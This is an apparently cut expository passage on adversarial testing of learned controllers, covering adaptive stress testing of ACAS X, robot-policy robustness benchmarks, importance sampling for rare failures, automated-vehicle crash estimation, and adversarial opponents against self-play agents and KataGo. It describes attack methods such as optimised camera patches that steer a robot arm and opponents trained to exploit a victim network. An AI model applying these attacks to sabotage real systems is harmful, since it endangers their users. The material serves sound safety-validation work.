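No tool found a violation in a neural-network-controlled steam condenser, whose pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds. Part-X also estimates how much of the range of inputs causes failure, and for the condenser its upper limit was 27 in a million. Such estimates need care, because for one of the requirements on the line of cars, the report lists an upper limit of zero although Part-X had found violations in all ten trials.

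### Rewarding the most probable route to failure

Falsification tools look for any failure, or the worst one, and in many settings these are easy to find. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane too late for any policy to avoid a collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore looks for the most probable failure. Its method also chooses disturbances one step at a time, whereas the cross-entropy method and Bayesian optimisation, in the forms described above, treat the entire scenario as one list of numbers.

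The adversary's reward has three parts. At every step, the adversary receives log p(x|s), the logarithm of the probability density of the disturbance x it chose, given the current state s. If the run ends in a failure, the adversary also receives a large fixed reward. If the run ends without one, the adversary loses an amount equal to the miss distance, a graded score of how close the run came to failing.

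Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among all the runs that fail, the most probable one earns the highest total reward. For normally distributed disturbances, a single disturbance of five standard deviations lowers the total by 12.5, while five disturbances of one standard deviation lower it by only 2.5 altogether. If either would cause the failure, the adversary earns more reward with the five smaller disturbances, whose joint probability density is about 22,000 times as high. But the fixed reward for reaching a failure has to be large enough, or the adversary earns more by choosing ordinary disturbances and never causing one.

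Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. Each prototype was a compiled program with an internal memory that the search could neither read nor reset to an earlier moment. But the random events in a simulation come from a random-number generator, and the same seed, or starting number, always produces the same events. The adversary therefore chose the seeds, and it returned to an earlier moment by restarting the simulation and replaying the seeds that had led there.

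The search used Monte Carlo tree search, in which each branch of the tree is a seed for the next step. From the start of an encounter, the algorithm follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average total reward after taking that branch, N is the number of visits to the current point, n is the number of times the algorithm has taken the branch, and c sets how much it explores. The second term is large for branches it has rarely tried. From time to time it adds a new random seed instead of following an old one. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it finishes the encounter with random seeds and then updates Q along the whole path. At the end, it returns the run with the highest reward.

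A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly, but only after a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three seconds for later ones. Otherwise, the adversary controlled how they flew. In 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, it found near collisions in 18. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, it found near collisions in 25. Random sampling, given the same computing time on the two-aircraft problem, found none.

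The 18 in 100 is not an accident rate, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision and the adversary then steered both aircraft. When the search found no near collision, the researchers could not tell whether it had missed one or none was possible from that starting position.

Most of the failures had several causes. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude just afterwards, before the pilot had reacted. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, straight towards it. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but the pilot's delay made the correction too late. Some of the three-aircraft failures came from a flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. ACAS X decides which aircraft climbs and which descends separately for each pair, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. They then all flew at the same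 vertical rate and closed in on each other without gaining any separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, and they and the TCAS team were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system fails and the other does not, by running a simulation of each system with the same seeds. They searched for each system failing alone from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best runs from each position. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these runs, from 10 starting positions, and TCAS alone failed in 39, from 22 starting positions. In conventional simulations of up to 75 million encounters, ACAS X had reduced the probability of a near collision by between 17% and 54%, so both kinds of test indicate that ACAS X is safer than TCAS. The 28 runs also show one reason why ACAS X, the newer system, sometimes does worse. It waits longer before it warns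 the pilots, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft climb or descend very fast.

### Searching over mazes

Layouts are harder to search than lists of throttle settings because a wall is either in a certain place or not, so small numerical changes have no obvious meaning. A simple approach is to start with several random layouts, keep the one on which the agent does worst, move a wall, and keep the change if the agent does even worse.

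The score is also noisy, since an agent may solve the same maze on one run and not on the next. Suppose an agent solves each of 1,000 mazes 90% of the time, and the tester tries each maze ten times. About 13 mazes will show six or fewer successes by chance. A search for the worst results will pick these mazes, so the tester has to retest the suspicious ones with fresh runs before calling them failures.

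Ruderman and colleagues optimised the structure of mazes and found simple ones that defeated their agents. The agents saw each maze in three dimensions from a first-person view. In ordinary runs, a program generated the mazes. The simple mazes weren't hard enough to explain the failures, so a more likely cause is a bias in the generator, which may rarely produce such mazes.

The same mazes also defeated other agents, so a tester can reuse them. This saves work because finding a bad maze may take many runs, while testing another agent on it takes only a few. A new agent that passes the old mazes could still fail on others, since nobody has yet searched for mazes that defeat that particular agent.

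### Robots that follow written instructions

Many newer robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. Researchers have tested how sensitive these models are to changes in the scene, either by working through a fixed list of changes or by optimising the changes to make the policy fail.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) uses a fixed list of seven aspects of the scene and changes each one in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table gives the success rates of OpenVLA, a widely used open model, and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, averaged over four groups of tasks.

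| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Noise in the image | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Layout of the objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| All changes | 15.6% | 69.6% |

Changes that a person would hardly notice, such as a shifted camera, made OpenVLA fail almost every time. The later version has an average success rate of 69.6%, but the rate varies widely with the kind of change. It copes well with new backgrounds and lighting, yet still fails in about two thirds of the trials when the arm starts in a different pose.

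Newer policies do much better. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 98.2% of trials on the original tasks, 96.2% of trials with a changed starting pose, and 87.8% of all the altered trials. The changes therefore multiply its failure rate by almost seven, from 1.8% to 12.2%. According to the paper, the method doesn't solve the problem of new viewpoints or large rearrangements of the objects.

These results are still averages over a new distribution. *LIBERO-Plus* is valuable because it shows which aspect of the scene a policy depends on and tests every policy on the same changes, but nobody chose those changes to defeat a particular policy. A policy that scores 88% on it could score 0% on some combination of ordinary changes that the benchmark leaves out.

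Wang, Han and colleagues, in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, did optimise the change. They designed attacks with three aims. Two are to disrupt the robot's movements in any way possible, and the third is to steer the arm along a path the attacker chooses. One version places a small colourful patch within the camera's view. The attacks reduced success on simulated tasks by up to 100%, but that figure comes from the most vulnerable case, so it can't be compared directly with the averages in the table.

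The two kinds of test also call for different responses. Remounting a camera can change its position, so an engineer should expect the failures in *LIBERO-Plus* in normal use. An optimised patch won't appear by accident, so it matters if someone might want to sabotage the robot, and otherwise mainly as evidence that the policy's movements can depend on a small part of the image unrelated to the task.

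### Are the failures too contrived to matter?

Whenever a search finds a failure, the manufacturer can object that it would never happen in practice. This objection matters because fixing improbable failures can make a system worse in ordinary use. In some of the ACAS X failures, two aircraft flew level at different altitudes until one of them suddenly accelerated towards the other as they were about to pass. ACAS X could guard against this by warning pilots earlier, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts. Lee and colleagues consider such manoeuvres extremely unlikely and leave it to the designers to weigh the risk against the extra alerts.

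One way to keep the disturbances realistic is to take their limits from field data, as Shi and colleagues did with their robot's orientation errors. The two-aircraft encounters in the ACAS X study came from a statistical model based on radar data from the entire United States airspace. But limiting each quantity separately doesn't make their combination realistic. Ten independent quantities will all be in the most extreme 5% of their recorded values only about once in 10 trillion cases. The adversary will still use such a combination if its reward doesn't discourage it.

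Limiting the search to scenarios that match field data may also exclude useful ones. The three-aircraft encounters in the same study were not based on comparable data. The simulator placed the aircraft evenly on a circle, all heading for the centre, and drew their speeds and altitudes from fixed ranges. These artificial encounters still exposed the coordination flaw, which was real and which two development teams considered worth fixing. An unrealistic scenario can reveal a genuine design mistake, even though it doesn't show how often the mistake will cause harm.

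Adaptive stress testing deals with improbable combinations by weighting failures by their likelihood during the search. The result depends on the accuracy of the probability model, which has the least data about the rare events that matter most here. According to Lee and colleagues, the sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive an earlier warning about nearby traffic that the simulator leaves out. In another encounter, the aircraft started in a position that they may never be able to reach in normal flight. The likelihoods are also hard to interpret because they are probability densities, not probabilities. Examples of failures of ACAS X that TCAS avoided have densities from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, and the researchers judged even the example with the highest density to be very rare in practice.

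The most probable route to failure can also be a poor guide to which type of failure is most common. Suppose one type can occur in only one way, with a probability of 1 in a million, and another can occur in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of 1 in a billion. A search for the most probable route returns the first type, but the second is ten times as common. To find the total probability, the tester has to add up the probabilities of all the routes, usually estimating the sum with importance sampling.

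Replaying the failure on hardware can show whether it was caused by an error in the simulator. A simulated robot may slip because the program models friction badly, in which case a real one would stay upright under the same disturbances. Shi and colleagues developed an attack in simulation that also made the real ANYmal lose its balance, so a simulator error could not explain that fall. Wang and colleagues likewise designed their patch to work in front of a real camera. A replay that doesn't reproduce the failure is less conclusive, because small differences in timing may have spoiled an attack that would work after some adjustment. Even a successful replay doesn't show how often the disturbances would occur on their own, because the tester supplies them.

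## Finding failures that occur once in 100,000 runs

An adversarial search deliberately picks dangerous scenarios, so the share of its runs that end in failure doesn't measure how often the policy will fail in ordinary use. But testers can estimate that rate from the same runs if they know how much more often the search chose each scenario than it would normally occur. This method is called importance sampling.

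### From a search to a failure rate

Suppose 1% of the scenarios that a robot meets are hard. It falls in one out of every 1,000 hard scenarios and never in the others, so its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. A million random runs would produce about ten falls. If the tester can recognise the hard scenarios in advance and runs only those, 10,000 runs also produce about ten falls. Hard scenarios are 100 times as common in this test as in ordinary use, so each fall counts as only a hundredth of a fall:

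(10 / 10,000) × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000.

The second test needs a hundredth as many runs as the first and is about as precise, because precision depends mainly on the number of failures. With ten failures, the standard error is about a third of the estimate.

In general, the tester draws scenarios from a proposal distribution q instead of the ordinary distribution P, and estimates the failure rate as

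p̂ = (1/n) Σ cᵢ P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the scenario in run i, and cᵢ is 1 if the policy failed in that run and 0 if it did not. The ratio P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) is the weight of the run, 0.01 in the example. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the test, on one condition. As *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states it, q must give some probability to every scenario that can occur under P and cause a failure.

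### When the proposal misses a type of failure

Suppose the robot also falls whenever a dog runs between its legs. This happens in 1 out of 100,000 ordinary scenarios, none of which the tester counted as hard. The true failure rate is now 2 in 100,000, but a test that includes only hard scenarios still gives about 1 in 100,000. Running more of these hard scenarios makes the estimate look more precise but doesn't correct it.

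The tester could meet the condition on q by drawing 1% of the scenarios from the ordinary distribution. In a test of 10,000 runs, that is 100 runs, which have a 0.1% chance of including the dog. So 999 tests out of 1,000 still give about 1 in 100,000, which is half the true rate. In the remaining test, the fall caused by the dog has a weight of about 100 and raises the estimate to about 1%, or 500 times the true rate. The average over all these tests is correct. But when a test misses the dog, its standard error doesn't reflect the missing failure, because the tester calculates it from the same runs.

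Drawing half of the scenarios from the ordinary distribution would cap the weights at 2, so a single fall would distort the estimate less. But there would still be only about a 5% chance that the dog appeared in any of 10,000 runs. Importance sampling finds failures faster only if the tester, or an algorithm, already has some idea of where to look.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

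Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise the hard scenarios for two kinds of simulated agent. The first controlled a humanoid body that had to stay standing, and it failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. The tester chose the starting pose from recordings of another agent that had stayed upright, which ruled out poses that were impossible to recover from. The second drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and the tester chose the shape of the track.

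After fewer than 300,000 training runs, the median humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 runs. Standard search methods such as the cross-entropy method make no progress because the only score is whether the agent fell, which is the same for almost every run. Training a network to predict falls from the finished agent's runs would also be hard, since 300,000 runs would include about three falls. A graded score, such as the lowest height of the head during a run, might have helped, but Uesato and colleagues wanted a method that works without one, and they did not compare the two approaches.

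They instead used failures from training, when earlier versions of the agent fell much more often. For each training run, they had a record of the starting pose, how far training had progressed, how much randomness the algorithm had added to the agent's actions, and whether the agent fell. They used the last 200,000 of these runs to train a network, called a failure probability predictor, to predict the probability of a fall.

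The predictor can be useful even if it is wrong about how often the finished agent falls. Suppose one pose is ten times as dangerous as another for every version of the agent, and an early version falls 100 times as often as the finished one. The early version then provides 100 times as many falls to learn from, and the predictor can learn which pose is more dangerous without knowing either version's exact failure rate.

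To search for a failure, the algorithm draws 10,000 random starting poses, predicts the risk of failure for each and runs the agent only from the pose with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this with new poses until the agent falls. For the car, it chooses from 1,000 tracks each time. The table gives the expected number of runs until the first failure (median and range over five agents of each kind).

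| Method | Humanoid | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) |
| Search guided by the predictor | 33 (19 to 56) | 5 (3 to 11) |

These speed-ups, about 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 200-fold for the car, are based on how many runs the guided search and random testing each need to find a failure with the same agent in the same simulator. They leave out the time needed to train the predictor. For the humanoid, random testing would take 77 hours on average to find a fall, while the guided search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training, so it was 61 times faster overall.

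The result also depends on how many candidates the predictor can choose from. With 1,000 poses per run instead of 10,000, the median search took 173 runs, and with 100,000 poses it took 11.

A simpler method is to repeat the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For the median humanoid agent, this took about 10,000 runs to find a failure, still far fewer than random testing needed. But one of the five agents had learned to cope with all of those starting poses and still fell when started in others.

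### The square-root rule

A search can keep returning to a single weakness, whereas an estimate of the failure rate has to account for all of them. If f(x) is the probability that the policy fails from starting condition x, the proposal that makes the estimate most precise is

q(x) proportional to P(x)√f(x).

To see why, note that each failure contributes the square of its weight to the variance. The part of the variance that depends on q is therefore

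Σ P(x)² f(x)/q(x), summed over all x.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this sum can never be smaller than the square of Σ P(x)√f(x), and the rule above attains that minimum.

The square-root rule can need fewer runs than testing each condition in proportion to f itself. Suppose half of all scenarios fail 1% of the time and the other half 0.01% of the time. A tester who follows f runs the first kind 100 times as often as the second. Failures of the second kind are then so rare in the test, and carry such large weights, that the estimate is no more precise than one from random testing. The square-root rule runs the first kind only ten times as often and needs about 40% fewer runs than either method for the same precision. If each scenario either always fails or never fails, f is 0 or 1 and the square root makes no difference.

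Nobody knows the true f, so Uesato and colleagues used the predictor in its place. Their algorithm draws starting conditions from the ordinary distribution, keeps each with probability √f(x), and runs the agent only from those it keeps. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the prediction is never zero for a condition that can cause a failure.

Uesato and colleagues then counted the runs needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability. For the humanoid, the guided method took 15,000 runs and random testing took 510,000, or 34 times as many. For the car, they took 750 and 11,000, a factor of 14. These gains are much smaller than in the search for a single failure, but they are stronger evidence that the predictor recognised all the main types of failure. If it had missed a common type, the estimates would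 often have been too low. The researchers could check the estimates only because they had measured the true rates with 20 million random runs of the humanoid and 5 million of the car.

The method also helps engineers choose between agents that all look safe. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. After 500,000 random runs, 36 of the versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. The guided method quickly exposed the weaker ones, and the version it chose failed less than a third as often as would be expected of one chosen by random testing. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so an engineer could not assume that the final version was the safest.

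### If old and new agents fail differently

All of these results depend on the finished agent failing in much the same situations as its earlier versions. If further training creates a new weakness, the old runs contain no examples of it, and the predictor may rate the dangerous conditions as safe. The estimate would then usually be too low, as in the example with the dog.

Uesato and colleagues mention several safeguards. A predictor that learns from weaker agents tends to overestimate the risk, so it seldom rules a condition out completely. For the humanoid, they designed the predictor to assign a higher risk to poses unlike any in its training data. A tester can also run random tests alongside the guided ones and use the random estimate if the random tests find at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs, but doesn't help with a new type of failure too rare for random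 testing to find.

The assumption is most doubtful when engineers have deliberately removed earlier versions' failures. The humanoid agent that coped with every pose from its old failures is a mild example. Even so, the guided search still found falls for all five agents.

### Automated cars in simulated traffic

For an automated car, a scenario includes everything that nearby drivers do, so the ordinary distribution P has to be a model of human driving. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) learned such a model from videos of traffic on a Californian highway. They simulated the tested car and five others on a two-kilometre stretch of the same road, and used the cross-entropy method to make the other cars' starting positions, speeds and driving styles more dangerous. The resulting proposal boxed the tested car in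 and made the cars behind it 20% faster. The rates they reported are for dangerous runs, not crashes. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision, which is the time left before an impact if nobody changes course or speed, fell below a threshold.

The guided runs produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as the same number of random runs in the same simulator. The paper also claims a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over real-world driving. But running the simulator faster than real time accounts for a factor of up to 30 per processor, and it would speed up random testing just as much.

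The guided runs may also have missed some failures. For a car that steered by camera images, the guided estimates were lower than the random ones at all four thresholds. At one threshold, the estimated failure rate was 19 in 100,000 from 50,000 guided runs and 43 in 100,000 from 50,000 random runs, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. This could be chance, since the four thresholds count many of the same events, but a proposal that neglected some kinds of danger would produce the same pattern.

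Weights are harder to control on longer drives because the weight of a run is the product of one ratio for every decision by every nearby driver. If the tester alters many decisions, these products vary so much that a few runs dominate the estimate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by leaving nearly all the traffic unchanged. At critical moments, its algorithm picks one nearby car and makes it more likely to do something dangerous. If the probability that a human driver would cut in at that moment is 1 in 10,000 and the algorithm raises it to 1 in 10, a crash that follows the cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash.

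A neural network learns how often to intervene. Feng and colleagues trained it only on the critical moments, because crashes are so rare that the other data would overwhelm the useful part. Its reward was negative after a crash, and more negative if the crash had a large weight, because large weights make the estimate imprecise. The researchers found that a network trained only on traffic it had generated could improve its reward by avoiding the crashes with large weights, which made the test underestimate the crash rate. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

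The table shows how many runs they needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Ordinary simulated traffic | Guided traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
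| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

Every speed-up is relative to random testing in the researchers' own simulated traffic, not to driving on public roads. For the first row, they also ran 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic, and the guided method gave the same crash rate within the precision of the test. They couldn't do a similar check on the tracks because it would have required driving millions of laps.

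The tests in the last two rows are also less realistic than they look. The real car drove among virtual cars, which followed a simplified traffic model to keep the number of laps manageable. The simulation sent the real car their positions by radio, so the tests could not include crashes caused by failing to detect another vehicle.

### How far a crash rate depends on the traffic model

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of this approach, developed by a group that includes several of the same researchers. *Part II* (2026) applies it to Autoware.Universe, a free automated driving system. In a simulated copy of Mcity, a University of Michigan test site, the system crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, while human drivers in Michigan crash about 3 times per million miles.

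A car that crashes this often hardly needs importance sampling, because random simulated driving would produce a crash about every 330 miles. A car as safe as a human driver would have to drive more than 3 million miles to crash ten times. The researchers caution that the software may not match commercial systems. But the test found previously unknown faults, including unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, and the developers fixed them.

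Recordings of ordinary driving contain too few crashes for the traffic model to learn how they happen, so Liu and colleagues added human errors. Each simulated driver sometimes briefly overlooks one of the six nearest road users, and the researchers adjusted the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crash types resembled real crash statistics. With only human drivers, the tuned model produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the real records.

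This agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the researchers had tuned the model to crash data. It also concerns traffic in which all the drivers are human, and such statistics do not reflect the rear-end collisions that an automated car could cause by braking earlier or harder than expected.

A wrong traffic model produces a wrong crash rate. If drivers cut in five times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes that follow a cut-in will be five times too low, and the rate of crashes that take two independent cut-ins will be 25 times too low. More runs can't correct this, because the algorithm calculates every weight from the same wrong model. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is meaningful only if the tester can estimate how people drive, but add that the search can still find dangerous scenarios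 when the model is inaccurate.

Liu and colleagues' method also assumes that the tested car tends to fail where a human driver would. It favours manoeuvres that are both reasonably common and likely to cause a crash, but it calculates the likelihood of a crash with a model of a human driver in place of the tested car. If the car fails where a person would cope easily, nothing in the algorithm makes that situation more frequent. Uesato and colleagues' method makes a similar assumption about old and new agents, and the remedy is similar. The algorithm leaves some of the traffic to ordinary behaviour, so unexpected failures can still occur, though perhaps no more often than in random testing.

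Tests with real cars can reveal some of these errors. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports that a real car running Autoware.Universe crashed with virtual vehicles at Mcity in a variety of ways, consistent with the simulation. The car drove only a few laps, so the test supports the simulation's predictions about the kinds of crash but can't confirm their rate. The test also used virtual traffic, as the simulation did.

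Driving on public roads provides a more independent check. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo had covered 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026. That is still less than the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, but less serious crashes are common enough to count. Federal records for four cities list 648 crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, but these involve three versions of the software. A company could test whether its simulator predicts the rate of less serious crashes for each version before relying on the simulator for rarer crashes.

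## Opponents trained to beat one particular policy

In the driving tests, the surrounding cars became more dangerous but still followed a model of human traffic. In a game, an opponent can make any legal move and is trying to win. The disturbance set therefore contains every way of playing, and the worst case is the opponent that plays best against the policy being tested. Researchers look for such opponents by training them, as they did with the adversaries that pushed walking robots.

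### Best responses and exploitability

The games in this section are zero-sum, meaning that one player gains exactly what the other loses. A best response to a policy is an opponent that gets the highest possible average result against it. The game's minimax value is the result a player can secure against perfect play. Exploitability is the difference between the two:

exploitability of π = max u(σ, π) − v, over all opponents σ,

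where u(σ, π) is the opponent's average result against the policy π, and v is the minimax value for the opponent's side. If the exploitability is zero, no opponent does better against this policy than it would against a perfect player.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. This policy, a policy that always plays rock, and perfect play all break even against an opponent that chooses at random, so testing against random opponents doesn't distinguish them. But an opponent that always plays paper gains 0.25 points per game against the first policy and 1 point per game against the second, and these gains are the two policies' exploitabilities.

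An exact calculation has to cover every decision point in the game. Researchers did this in 2011 for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points. The no-limit form, in which players choose their bet sizes, has about 10¹⁶⁰, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. For games of that size, a tester has to train an opponent or write one by hand.

A perfectly trained opponent would be a best response to the policy, but training seldom gets that far, so the opponent's result is only a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. A tester who has trained several opponents can use the highest result as the bound.

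Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, checked how far such bounds fall short by comparing two methods on very simple policies for limit hold'em, where the exact answer is known. Local best response, which involves no training, uses the policy's own betting probabilities to work out which cards the policy is likely to hold, looks a short way ahead, and estimates the rest of the hand with a simple poker-specific rule. The other method, which they developed, trains a neural network and combines it with a deeper search. The table gives the opponent's winnings per hand in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets), added up over the two seats.

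| Policy under test | Local best response | Trained opponent | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,310 | 2,270 | 2,330 |
| Acts at random | 5,690 | 7,960 | 8,800 |

Against the policy that always calls, local best response comes slightly closer to the exact figure than the trained opponent does, because its rule happens to describe that policy perfectly. Against the random policy, local best response misses about 35% of the possible winnings, while the trained opponent misses about 10%.

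Nobody knows the exact figure for serious no-limit programs, and the bound depends heavily on the set-up. Lisý and Bowling, who developed local best response, used it in 2017 to test the no-limit poker programs of the time. Timbers and colleagues report that it won between 496 and 3,763 thousandths of a big blind per hand against a single fixed policy, depending on which actions the testers allowed. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on average, so the highest figure is about five times that loss. A tester who had tried only the least favourable setting would have reported a smaller loss than folding every hand would produce. In another group's experiment, the results for one policy ranged from −867 to 46. A negative result means that the opponent lost money, but a better opponent might still have won.

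### Where self-play leads in theory and in practice

An idealised form of self-play provably converges to an unexploitable policy. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player repeatedly plays a best response to the average of the other's past play. In two-player zero-sum games, these averages approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone and each player's policy has zero exploitability.

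The averaging is essential. Suppose each new version of a policy plays a best response only to the latest version. If the first version always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, so a developer who tests each one against the one before would see a perfect record, even though every version has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

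In fictitious play, each new version instead responds to the average of all earlier versions. Several versions in a row may still play paper, but later ones switch to scissors once paper is too common in the average. Starting from rock, the average's exploitability falls to about 0.08 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 10,000, as the shares of the three moves approach a third each.

Practical self-play departs from this ideal in several ways. Training changes a neural network a little at a time instead of computing a best response, so the network can settle on a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different opponent would beat it. Developers usually deploy one of the latest networks rather than an average over the whole training history. A network may also lose the ability to counter an old strategy once its training partners stop using it. Self-play seldom reaches unusual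 situations, as the earlier example of five unlikely moves illustrated. *ApproxED* (2023), which proposes methods that directly reduce an estimate of exploitability, reports that earlier methods for finding equilibria in games with continuous actions usually cycle or diverge.

There was some reason to expect fewer problems in a game like Go. In a transitive game, players can be ranked so that the higher-ranked player wins, and Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games become more transitive as skill increases. Beginners might have strategies that beat one another in a cycle, but top players would differ mainly in strength. If so, an opponent that beats a superhuman program should be a very strong player.

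### Robots that lose to an opponent lying on the floor

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated wrestlers, kickers and a runner that other researchers had trained through self-play. Those victims had played against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary could play any number of matches against the victim but had no access to the victim's network. It received a reward only at the end of each match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

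The blocker that won 86% of its matches lay contorted on the floor while the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers blinded the runner by replacing its readings of the opponent's joints with fixed values from a typical starting position, then tested it against the same blockers.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
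| Trained by ordinary self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Trained against this runner | 86% | 1% |

The runner did far better against the adversary when it could not observe its opponent, although it needed those observations against an ordinary blocker. The adversary therefore won almost entirely through the observations its body produced, rather than by physically blocking the runner. Extra information could never hurt an ideal decision-maker, which could always ignore it. But the runner's network had learned to react to the opponent's joint positions, and the adversary found positions that produced disastrous reactions.

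The attack was less successful in sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses at once. The humanoid adversary learned to kneel stably in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of their matches. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches against the other two victims, fewer than an ordinary self-play opponent did. A tester who ran only the adversary would have underestimated how beatable these two policies were.

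Gleave and colleagues then tried to fix the runner by training it further against the adversary. This cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against an ordinary blocker. When they trained the runner against both kinds of opponent, it still resisted the adversary, but the ordinary blocker won 57% of matches, up from 48% before the extra training.

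New adversaries, trained from scratch against each version of the repaired runner, won at least as often as the first one had. They did so by lying where the runner would trip over them. The repair seems to have removed the confusion that the first adversary exploited, so the new ones had to rely on physical contact.

These policies were far from the best possible, and some already lost to random opponents. So the experiments did not show whether a much stronger policy would have similar weaknesses.

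### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose a harder target, KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available program for Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opposing group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

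KataGo's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. When KataGo plays directly from these probabilities, it is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Normally it also looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, the method used in the ACAS X study, and evaluates each new position with the network. Each addition to the search tree counts as a visit. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits per move.

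The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. But before and during its games, it could give KataGo's network any position and read the output. It had no access to the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access, and KataGo is free to download.

The adversary also used tree search, with one change. A Go program's search normally assumes that the opponent will choose moves as the program itself would, so it rejects traps that a good player would notice. In the modified search, the adversary chooses its own moves as usual, but on the victim's turns the algorithm samples a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's network. If a trap works only when KataGo makes a particular mistake, and its network makes that mistake 90% of the time, the modified search would find that the trap succeeds nine times out of ten, whereas an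 ordinary search would treat it as a bad move.

This model of KataGo is accurate only when KataGo plays without search. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the adversary's tree. This predicts KataGo's moves better but takes much more computation. An adversary that uses 600 visits per move and simulates a KataGo that uses 100 needs about 60,000 visits for each move. They therefore used the first model for most of the work.

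The researchers started from a network with random weights, partly to encourage it to look for weaknesses instead of imitating good play. Such a network loses almost every game against KataGo, so it has hardly any wins to learn from. Training the network to also predict details such as who would own each point on the board helped, because it could practise this even in lost games. A curriculum of easier opponents helped too. KataGo's developers had published networks from throughout its training, so the adversary first played an early one and moved on to a later one each time it won more than half of its games.

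### Winning because KataGo passes

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network when that network played without search. The adversary's training used about 20 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

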